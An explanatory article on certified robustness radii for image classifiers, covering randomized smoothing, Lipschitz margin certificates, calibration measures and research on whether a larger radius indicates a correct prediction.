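# Certified robustness radius and the confidence a classifier's prediction deserves

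## What a certified radius guarantees and what confidence means

Certified robustness is an area of machine learning in which researchers prove limits on how easily a classifier's answer can change. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. Battista Biggio and co-authors showed in 2013 that an attacker can fool a trained classifier by adding a computed disturbance to its input. Christian Szegedy and co-authors independently found that on deep image networks the disturbance can be too small for a person to notice. Such a disturbance is called an adversarial perturbation.

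Many defences against adversarial perturbations worked only until someone wrote a better attack. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input up to a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the label, whatever method the attacker uses. But the person using the classifier usually wants to know how likely the label is to be right. The two quantities seem related, since a label that a tiny change can alter looks unreliable. How closely they are related is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without exact definitions of both.

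### The statement that a certificate proves

Write f for the classifier and x for the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, define a radius of x as any number R for which

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most R.

Distance usually means Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images' pixel values. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 corresponds to changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum, or to changing 1,000 values by about 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale of a standard image file.

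The robust radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. An attack-estimated radius is an upper bound, because it is the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation that a search program has found, and a smaller one may exist. If the certified radius is 0.4 and the attack-estimated radius is 0.9, the robust radius is between 0.4 and 0.9.

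The robust radius of a large network is hard to compute exactly. As Brau and colleagues recall, deciding robustness is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common component, so exact methods can become far too slow as the network grows. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of certificate. An exact certificate equals the robust radius. Linear classifiers have one, because the boundary between their labels is flat and a short formula gives the distance to it. A conservative certificate never exceeds the robust radius but may fall well short of it. An approximate certificate is computed by random sampling and holds with a stated high probability. The proofs behind all three assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a computed radius can be slightly too large.

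Inferring confidence from a certified radius is difficult because a small radius may mean that the decision boundary is near the input, or only that the proof gives a loose bound.

The definition of a robust radius does not include the correct label. A program that answers "cat" to every image has an infinite robust radius at every input, but it is correct only when the image shows a cat. Some researchers do include correctness. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, require the classifier to return the true label throughout a "guarded area" around an input. This can be checked on a test set, where the true labels are known, but not in deployment, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to certifying correctness at the moment of prediction. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies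 correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. This measures correctness and stability together over many labelled inputs, but for a single new input the certificate guarantees only stability.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing produces approximate certificates and works on networks far too large for exact methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that later work builds on. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, where g(x) is the label f returns most often on copies of x with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

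1. Fix σ. It stays the same for all inputs.
2. Make a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in the standard setting), run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
3. Make a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies (100,000), run f on each, and count the votes for the candidate. The copies have to be fresh because a label that won the first round partly by luck would look too popular if the same sample also measured its vote share.
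4. Compute a lower bound p₁ on the candidate's true vote share, the share that it would get from infinitely many copies. The bound comes from a textbook confidence interval for a proportion and holds with probability 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
5. If p₁ is above one half, return the candidate together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 50% and 1.645 when p is 95%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%.

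If σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels 95,200 of the 100,000 noisy copies "cat", the observed vote share is 95.2%. The lower bound at α = 0.001 is then about 95.0%, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41.

It may seem odd that a count of votes on random noise can rule out every deliberate attack. The reason is overlap. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and if the move is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old cloud and the new one largely coincide. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst that can happen. Among all base classifiers with a vote share of at least p₁ at x, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, and after a move of length d its vote share is

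Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ).

In the example, moving the input by 0.25 can lower the share from 95% to 74% at worst, and moving it by 0.41 can lower the share to 50%, where the majority may flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The formula treats every vote against the candidate as a vote for one single rival. If p₂ is an upper bound on the share of the strongest rival, the general form is

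R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

which reduces to the simpler one when p₂ = 1 − p₁. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 80% and p₂ = 5%, the general form yields 0.31 and the simple form 0.21. The standard procedure uses the simple form, so it gives away some radius when the dissenting votes scatter over many labels.

| Lower bound on the vote share | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.50 | Radius at σ = 1.00 |
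|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 99.993% (all 100,000 votes agree) | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The last row gives the largest possible certified radius. Even when every copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot prove a vote share of 100%. The best available lower bound is α^(1/n), which is 99.993% for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. At σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius to about 0.95, even for an input whose robust radius is infinite. The maximum grows slowly with more sampling, from 0.62 with 1,000 copies to 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. All inputs with unanimous votes get the same radius, however different their true distances from the boundary.

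The table also shows how much the radius depends on σ, which the engineer chooses. For a given vote share, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also obscures more of the image and spreads the votes across classes. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 67% accuracy when no radius was required. For radius 3.0, the best choice was σ = 1.00, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% accuracy with no required radius. A radius therefore means little without its σ. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote g, so a tiny perturbation may still change the base classifier's own answer on the clean image.

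Recent work has extended randomized smoothing to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a second model to sort the answers to noisy images into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". They then certified the majority class against changes to the image, but not to the text. Other work aims to make certification faster, since the usual procedure runs the network 10,000 to 100,000 times per input. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of those runs with an analytic approximation and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Certifying a whole multimodal system remains hard, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

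### The Lipschitz margin certificate

Another family of certificates needs no sampling and has no α. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest one. Suppose that there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change: when the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores, taken as a vector, moves by at most L · d. The smallest L for which this always holds is the Lipschitz constant of the network, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. The lead of the top score over the runner-up is the margin. A perturbation that changes the label has to use up the whole margin first, and at a limited rate of change this takes a minimum distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the label is safe within

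R = margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises. If L = 1 and the scores are 3.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network.

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute exactly. For a layered network, the product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L. Any upper bound keeps the certificate valid, but this one can be far too large. In one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times the true constant, which makes the certified radius smaller by the same factor. A user who took that network's tiny radii as a sign of doubtful predictions would have been mistaken, because the radii were tiny mostly due to the loose bound.

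Current designs avoid the problem by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and training the network for large margins. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. But attention, the core operation in language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built around attention, with certified radii comparable to those of the older image architectures.

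A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label unchanged and increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same.

### Four numbers that go by the name of confidence

The certificate's confidence is 1 − α, or 99.9% in the standard setting of randomized smoothing. It is the probability, over the random draws of noise, that the procedure does not return a false radius. It concerns only the sampling. In the example with 95,200 votes, tightening α from 0.001 to 0.000001 would raise the confidence to 99.9999%, and the radius would still round to 0.41, but the picture would be no more likely to show a cat. The confidence also applies to each input separately, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

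The vote share describes how the base classifier behaves on noisy copies of one image. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high σ, the distributions of noisy and natural images barely overlap. The votes therefore depend heavily on whether the base classifier was trained on noisy images, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply when it was not. A wrong label can also receive 95% of the votes. If the base classifier tends to label foxes "cat", it will mostly label noisy copies of a fox "cat" too.

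A neural network itself supplies the softmax score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the sum of the results, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax score is the largest of these, and *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses "confidence" in this sense. With two labels and a margin of 0.7, the softmax score is 67%. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten raises it to 99.9% without changing the labels or the certified radius. Engineers routinely rescale raw scores by dividing them by a constant called the temperature. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks that are both robust and calibrated, notes that this also divides the Lipschitz constant by the temperature. So a softmax score can take almost any value for a given radius, depending on the scale of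 the raw scores.

Warranted confidence is the probability that the label is right, given all the evidence available about the model, the data and the input. Decisions should be based on this probability, but no certificate provides it. If the picture in the example came from a wildlife camera at night, and the classifier got 700 of the last 1,000 pictures from this camera right, then without further evidence the warranted confidence is around 70%. The certificate's confidence is still 99.9%, the vote share is still 95.2%, and the softmax score may well be 98%. In some linear models, the distance from the boundary can be converted exactly into a probability of being right, but a certificate for a deep network comes with no such formula.

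### Calibration, calibration error and the Brier score

Checking a stated confidence of 80% requires many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Emde and colleagues describe the two usual ways of measuring how far a classifier is from being calibrated.

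To compute the expected calibration error, we sort predictions into bins by their stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with 90% confidence, all of them right, and five with 50% confidence, two of them right. The gap is 10 percentage points in each bin, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

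The Brier score is a mean squared error. The top-label version averages the squared difference between each prediction's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. (The full version sums the squared errors over all the labels.) In the example, the five correct predictions at 90% have squared errors of 0.01 each and the five at 50% have squared errors of 0.25 each, so the Brier score is 0.13. Lower is better for both measures.

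Expected calibration error and the Brier score can rank classifiers differently. A second classifier could give the same ten labels, seven of them right, but assign 70% confidence to every one. Its expected calibration error would be zero. Its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the first classifier's 0.13, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. A user who has to decide which cases to pass on to a human expert needs that separation at least as much as calibration.

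Neither measure applies directly to a certified radius, because a radius is a distance and can exceed 1. The radii in the table above go up to 3.81. Checking whether radii are calibrated requires a rule that converts distances into probabilities, and the certificate does not include one. Checking whether correct predictions tend to have larger radii than wrong ones is still possible, since that requires only a ranking.

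### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

One reason a prediction can deserve low confidence is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data because the input's features do not determine the class. For example, some people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like other people's 7. If 60% of the writers who produce a given shape meant a 1, the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time on that shape. Only another feature, such as the writer's identity, would improve that accuracy.

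Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, often because the training data is too scarce or unrepresentative. A classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using daylight photographs may label an infrared picture "dog" even when it is clear enough that anyone used to infrared would see a cat. Training the classifier on a few thousand labelled infrared images would remove most of the doubt.

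The radius formulas use σ and a vote share, or a margin and a Lipschitz constant. They don't include the number of training examples that resembled the input, so a shortage of such examples can affect a certified radius only through the function that training produced.

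## The view that a certificate secures the label and leaves confidence open

A certificate rules out one cause of a wrong label. If the image a classifier receives has a certified radius of 0.4 and an attacker changed it by less than that, the classifier would have given the original the same label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) argued in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that this makes the label secure but does not show how confident the user should be in it.

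### Security and confidence

Kumar and colleagues distinguish failure through an adversarial attack from failure through epistemic uncertainty, in which they include both a shortage of representative training data and a lack of useful features in the input. (A lack of useful features is aleatoric uncertainty in the terms used above, but their argument works for either.) The certificate deals only with the attack. Suppose a classifier learned to tell benign from malignant moles almost entirely from photographs of light skin, and a doctor uses it on a patient with dark skin. If the certified radius is large, the doctor can be sure that no small tampering with the pixels has flipped the label. But the doctor probably wasn't worried about tampering, and needs to know whether a classifier trained on few such patients is right about this one, so that a specialist can take over if it may not be.

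Kumar and colleagues add that randomized smoothing discards the softmax scores. If the base classifier scores one noisy copy at 51% for "cat" and another at 99%, the two count equally in the vote. They imagine a two-class classifier that gives 95% of the noisy copies the same label, each time with a low score. The certified radius would be large, but they argue that the user should have very little confidence in the label.

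If the base classifier votes for the same class on all 100,000 noisy copies of an input, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, whether it scores that class at 51% on every copy or at 99%.

With two classes, such a case requires an unusually flat function. Suppose the scores on the noisy copies follow a bell curve centred on 51%. If their standard deviation is 5 percentage points, only 58% of the copies score above 50%, and the radius is about 0.05. For 95% of the copies to score above 50%, the standard deviation must be at most 0.6 points, even though the noise disturbs every pixel of every copy. So with two classes, a low score usually comes with a split vote and a small radius.

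With a thousand classes, a label can rank first with a score of 20% if no other label scores above 2%, and it can stay first on every copy while its score moves by several points. The loss of information that Kumar and colleagues describe is therefore mainly a problem for classifiers with many classes.

### Three demonstrations from the definitions

The view has support that does not depend on any network's behaviour. The following three demonstrations are pieces of reasoning, not experimental findings.

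The program that answers "cat" to every image is robust at an infinite radius, as Cohen and colleagues note. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states that the guarantee holds whichever class the smoothed classifier predicts. With ten equally common classes, the warranted confidence in "cat" is 10%, yet the standard procedure would give every image the largest certified radius it can produce.

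Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of its inputs, and we rename its classes in a circle, so that it outputs "dog" where it used to output "cat", "horse" where it used to output "dog", and so on. The class boundaries and vote counts don't change, so each input keeps its certified radius. But every label that was right is now wrong, so the accuracy is at most 5%. No table for converting radii into probabilities of being right could be correct for both classifiers. Telling them apart requires labelled examples, which a list of radii doesn't contain.

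The third demonstration extends the point about temperature from the Lipschitz margin certificate to randomized smoothing. Dividing the raw scores by 10 lowers a two-class softmax score from 99% to 61% but doesn't change the order of the raw scores. The classifier therefore assigns each noisy copy of the input the same class as before, and the certified radius stays the same.

This last demonstration holds only for hard votes. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020), a paper on training robust classifiers, also describes a soft version of randomized smoothing, which averages the softmax scores over the noisy copies and uses those averages in the radius formula in place of the vote shares. If every copy scores 99% in a two-class problem, the soft radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.58, ignoring sampling error. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the scores to 61% and the soft radius to 0.07. As the temperature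 approaches zero, the soft radius approaches the hard-vote radius. The soft radius therefore includes some information about the scores, but an engineer can change it without changing the network's accuracy.

The demonstrations prove that a large certified radius does not by itself entail that the label is right, that it is probably right, or that the network gave it a high score. They do not prove that radius and correctness are statistically unrelated in the classifiers people train and use. Nobody deploys a constant classifier or one with its class names rotated. A trained network labels most of its training images correctly, and the images it still gets wrong may well tend to be close to a decision boundary. *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassified inputs, found smaller robust radii for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones in experiments on several architectures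 and datasets, though those radii were estimated, not certified.

Trained networks can also give a wrong label a large certified radius, at least when someone sets out to make them do it. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced images that still look natural to a person but that a smoothed classifier mislabels and certifies. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, these images had a mean certified radius of 0.65 at σ = 0.50, against 0.47 for unmodified photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the manipulated images have larger radii on average across all their settings, but their own figures for ImageNet do not bear this out:

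| Dataset and σ | Mean radius, unmodified images | Mean radius, mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The certificates were all valid, although the labels were wrong. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the more general point that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or manipulated, because both kinds can have certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues produced their images by deliberately searching for bad cases, so the images show that a trained network can give a wrong label with a large radius, but not how often it does so for ordinary photographs.

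### The scatter plots of 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested ordinary photographs on two smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. (A ResNet is a standard type of image network, and the number is its layer count.) They set σ to 0.25, computed a softmax score and a certified radius for each image, and plotted one against the other.

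Kumar and colleagues report that the radii correlated "very little" with the scores for both classifiers. On CIFAR-10, some images had high scores and small radii, while on ImageNet, many had low scores and large radii. The researchers also compared sample images that had small radii and high scores with images that had large radii and low scores, and saw no pronounced visual difference between the two groups. This comparison is only an illustration, since they describe no measurement of how sure human viewers were.

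These plots show that the mismatch occurs in trained networks on unmanipulated photographs, which the three demonstrations could not show. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low score, though a handful would have been enough to establish that a large radius does not guarantee a high score.

The claim of very little correlation is harder to assess. Kumar and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in their text, so readers have to judge the strength of the relationship by eye. They also point out that many images in the ImageNet plot sit at the largest radius the procedure can certify, about 0.95. These images' robust radii may differ widely, and the plot cannot show whether those differences go with differences in score.

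Zhai and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 correctly classified and certified 67% of the images, with an average certified radius of 0.470 when wrong predictions are counted as zero. The correct predictions alone therefore had an average radius of about 0.70, roughly three quarters of the maximum certifiable radius. The same calculation for the CIFAR-10 classifier gives an average radius of about 0.55. Using a million noisy copies per image instead of 100,000 would raise the maximum only to about 1.09.

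Kumar and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's scores are lower than CIFAR-10's because ImageNet has so many more classes. With many classes, a label can score only 13% and still be well ahead of every rival. For example, if the top raw score on image A is 5 points ahead of 999 equal rivals, its softmax score is 13%. If the top raw score on image B is 1 point ahead of a single rival, and all other classes are negligible, its softmax score is 73%. Doubling all the raw scores, which is equivalent to halving the temperature, raises A to 96% and B to 88%. This reverses the order of the two images without changing any label or hard vote. With many classes, the shape of a plot of score against radius therefore depends partly on the temperature.

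It also matters which score the plot shows, because different scores relate to the radius in different ways. Kumar and colleagues refer to the prediction scores "for the input images", which could mean the network's score on the clean image or its average over the noisy copies. If the network assigns a copy to another label, the original label's score on that copy is at most 50%, because the other label scores at least as high. So if a label's average score over the copies is s, its vote share is at least 2s − 1. A high average score therefore rules out a very small radius. For example, an average score of 95% guarantees a vote share of at least 90%, and so a certified radius of at least about 0.32 at σ = 0.25.

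A classifier can give a clean image a high score even when its certified radius is small, because the radius depends on a vote over noisy copies that doesn't include the clean image. If the plots show scores on clean images, part of the mismatch on CIFAR-10 may come from testing the network on clean images after training it on noisy ones.

The experiment's most important omission is whether the predictions are correct. It compares the certified radius with a softmax score, but the user wants to know how much confidence a prediction deserves. Kumar and colleagues' method puts a guarantee on the score, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee calibration. A weak correlation between radius and score is compatible with very different conclusions. The network might have mislabelled most of the ImageNet images with low scores and large radii, in which case the scores were a sign of error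 and the radii were not. Or it might have labelled most of them correctly, in which case the radius was the better guide and the scores were low because there are a thousand classes.

This would be simple to test. A researcher could group the test images by certified radius, count the correct predictions in each group, and check whether the softmax score separates correct from incorrect predictions within a group. The data for this test existed in 2020, since the true labels of both benchmarks are public.

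The result is also six years old and comes from one noise level and one network per dataset. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer smoothed classifiers. Many of these include a diffusion denoiser, a network that removes the noise from each copy before the base classifier labels it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still takes a majority vote over the denoised copies and returns a label with a radius, so a 51% score still counts as much as a 99% score. Its experiments used 10,000 copies per image, which lowers the ceiling on the radius at σ = 0.25 to 0.80, so even more images would reach it.

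Denoising could change the scatter itself, however. Denoised copies resemble ordinary photographs much more than noisy ones do, so their scores may be closer to the score on the clean image. It is an open question whether this strengthens the link between score and radius. Papers on these systems tend to focus instead on certifying more images at larger radii. *DiffSmooth* (2023), for example, reports certified accuracy at a series of radii and the average certified radius.

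### What a larger average radius has meant for accuracy

The average certified radius became a standard way to rank smoothed classifiers after 2020. Zhai and colleagues used it because one classifier often has higher certified accuracy at small radii and another at large ones. They averaged the certified radii over a test set and counted every wrong prediction as zero. If wrong predictions kept their radii, a classifier that always predicts the same class would have the best possible average.

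Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the zeros do not solve the problem. If there are K classes, a program that always outputs the most common one is right on at least one K-th of the test set. Each of those images gets the largest radius that n noisy copies can certify, so the average is at least

(1/K) · σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

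This grows without limit as n increases. The constant classifier can therefore reach any average, however high, if someone pays for enough sampling.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and two equally common classes. They compare the constant classifier, which is right half the time, with a classifier that gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image. After the majority vote, the second classifier is right on every image. The last row of the table follows from the same formulas but is not in their paper.

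| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier (50% right) | Average radius, accurate classifier (100% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.27 |

The ranking flips twice as the sampling budget grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 100%. At σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This raises the average as much as increasing another image's vote share from zero to 76%, which would correct a wrong prediction.

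To see whether this bias had affected research, Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customized model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the leading training methods did better on easy images but worse on hard ones than plain training on noisy images.

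To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to neglect hard images. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the network usually mislabelled under noise, leaving 58% of the CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 1.00. They then showed the network the easy images more often and chose more difficult noise for them. The resulting classifier's average certified radius was 0.844, the highest yet reported on CIFAR-10 at this noise level, compared with 0.534 for plain training. Its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for plain training.

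The share of test images classified correctly with a radius of at least 2.5 rose from 2.3% to 16.1%, and Sun and colleagues stress that the field has made progress. But a user who trusted the classifier with the larger average radius more would have picked the one that is wrong more often. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns certain difficult faces.

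People whose faces are difficult to classify run a further risk. Sun and colleagues found that, with the leading training methods, more images have almost all their noisy copies mislabeled. If those copies get many different wrong labels, the procedure abstains or returns a small radius, but if they get the same wrong label, the user receives a wrong answer with a large certified radius. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the copies get the same wrong label.

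As a replacement, they propose the distribution of vote shares for the correct label over the whole test set. One classifier is then better than another only if, at every threshold from 50% to 100%, more of the test images have a vote share at least that high. If the sampling budget is fixed, they would also accept the best certified accuracy at each radius. Both measures require true labels, as does the average certified radius, which assigns misclassified images a radius of zero.

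This critique is about ranking classifiers by their average certified radius. Within a single classifier, predictions with larger radii may still be right more often, but the typical radius of a correct prediction can differ between classifiers. Dividing the average certified radius by the accuracy gives the mean radius of a correct prediction, which at σ = 1.00 is 1.04 for the plainly trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 2.01 for the one trained to neglect hard images. A user who had learned from experience with one of them which radii to trust would have to learn it again for the other, even with the same noise level and the same photographs.

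## The view that distance from the decision boundary is evidence of correctness

If a classifier is right more often when the radius is larger, a user can send the predictions with the smallest radii to a human expert and accept the rest. The case for this is strongest in simple models, where the distance to the decision boundary exactly determines the model's probability.

### Logistic regression

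Logistic regression is a standard method for telling two classes apart. It multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Write w for the list of weights and ‖w‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The boundary is the flat surface on which the total w·x + b is zero, and the distance from x to this surface is

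R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The model's probability for the class it predicts is 1/(1 + exp(−|w·x + b|)), so

p = 1/(1 + exp(−‖w‖ · R)).

With ‖w‖ = 2, a radius of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.55, a radius of 1 gives 0.88, and a radius of 2 gives 0.98. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent formula that links the radius to the model's loss, the penalty that training minimizes.

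The model's estimate p is sometimes also the warranted confidence. Suppose two species of flower are equally common, and the measurements of each species scatter around their average in a round, bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages are 2 apart, the best boundary runs midway between them, and Bayes' theorem gives the formula above with ‖w‖ = 2. The classifier then correctly labels 88% of flowers at distance 1 from the boundary. Given that distance, nothing else about a flower's measurements changes the probability.

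The right value of ‖w‖ depends on the data, however. If the averages are 4 apart, ‖w‖ is 4, and a radius of 1 deserves 98% confidence instead of 88%. (The formula also gives near-certainty to inputs very far from all the training data, where nothing supports it.)

With more than two classes, the radius no longer fixes the probability. Suppose there are K classes and the same steepness ‖w‖ applies to every pair. The radius is the distance to the nearest rival class. If all the other rivals are negligible, the two-class formula still holds. If all K − 1 rivals are equally near, the probability falls to 1/(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖w‖ · R)). With ‖w‖ = 2 and a radius of 1, the probability is between 45% and 88% for ten classes, and between 0.7% and 88% for a thousand. (Giraudon and colleagues state bounds of this kind, but the upper and lower limits are swapped in their printed proposition.)

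Deep networks have curved boundaries, so none of these formulas applies to them exactly. Giraudon and colleagues tested whether a similar relationship still holds. Because the radius in the two-class formula is proportional to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), they plotted the radii of images against the log-odds that the model gave to the true label. For logistic regression on 100 images from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, a straight line explained 93% of the variation in radius. They report that the radius also grew linearly, apart from some outliers, for LeNet5, a small image network, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but they give no measure of fit for either.

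The radii were rough estimates. At each distance, a program tried up to 5,000 random directions and halved the distance if any of them changed the label. If the boundary is flat, the best of 5,000 random directions in MNIST's 784-pixel space overestimates the distance to it by a factor of seven or eight. This error has little effect on a straight-line fit if the factor is similar for every image.

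Giraudon and colleagues conclude that a sample's radius depends on its difficulty and typicality. When they split 100 images into an easier and a harder half, the mean radius in the easier half was about 2.2 times as large for LeNet5 and 2.6 times as large for the ResNet-18. But they set the radius of every misclassified image to zero, which widens the difference. They also measured difficulty by the network's loss, which for a correctly classified image depends only on the softmax score. So the finding mostly shows that the radius and the softmax score rise together, which is not evidence that either one identifies errors.

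It contrasts with the scatter plots in which Kumar and colleagues found very little correlation between the two. The scale may explain part of the difference. Scores of 99% and 99.99% nearly coincide on a plot of softmax scores, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

### A ranking without probabilities

In randomized smoothing, the radius and the vote share determine each other exactly. The formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) can be solved for the vote share:

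p₁ = Φ(R/σ).

At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.41 always means a vote share of 95%, for any network and any image. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training smoothed classifiers, calls this a "direct correspondence" between prediction confidence and robustness. Because confidence here means the vote share, the correspondence holds by algebra and would hold even for a classifier that gets every label wrong.

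Under the formula, a larger vote share always gives a larger radius, so sorting inputs by either one produces the same order. If the vote share tends to be higher for correct predictions, the radius does too, and it separates correct from incorrect predictions exactly as well.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well such an order separates right from wrong predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct predictions have radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have radii of 0.5 and 0.1. In five of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one has the larger radius, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the radii, so doubling or squaring them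 all leaves it unchanged.

For the same reason, an AUROC does not measure how likely a prediction with a radius of 0.4 is to be right. Estimating that requires a table of accuracy by radius, compiled from labelled examples, which holds only for one network, one σ and inputs of the same kind.

Such tables can differ greatly between networks. Giraudon and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack. On 60 images, the average ratio of radius to log-odds was 0.25 for the ordinary network and 1.49 for the adversarially trained one. If these averages held exactly, a radius of 1 would correspond to a softmax score of about 98% in the first network and 66% in the second.

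A ranking by certified radius also has ties at the top, because all images with unanimous votes get the same radius. The radius cannot help find an error among them.

### Searching for the boundary

Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng tested the view directly in *RAT*. They measured how well the radius separates a trained network's correct predictions from its errors, and compared it with the softmax score. They call their radii robust radii, but they estimated them with attacks. They also measured the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any single pixel value, rather than the Euclidean distance used so far.

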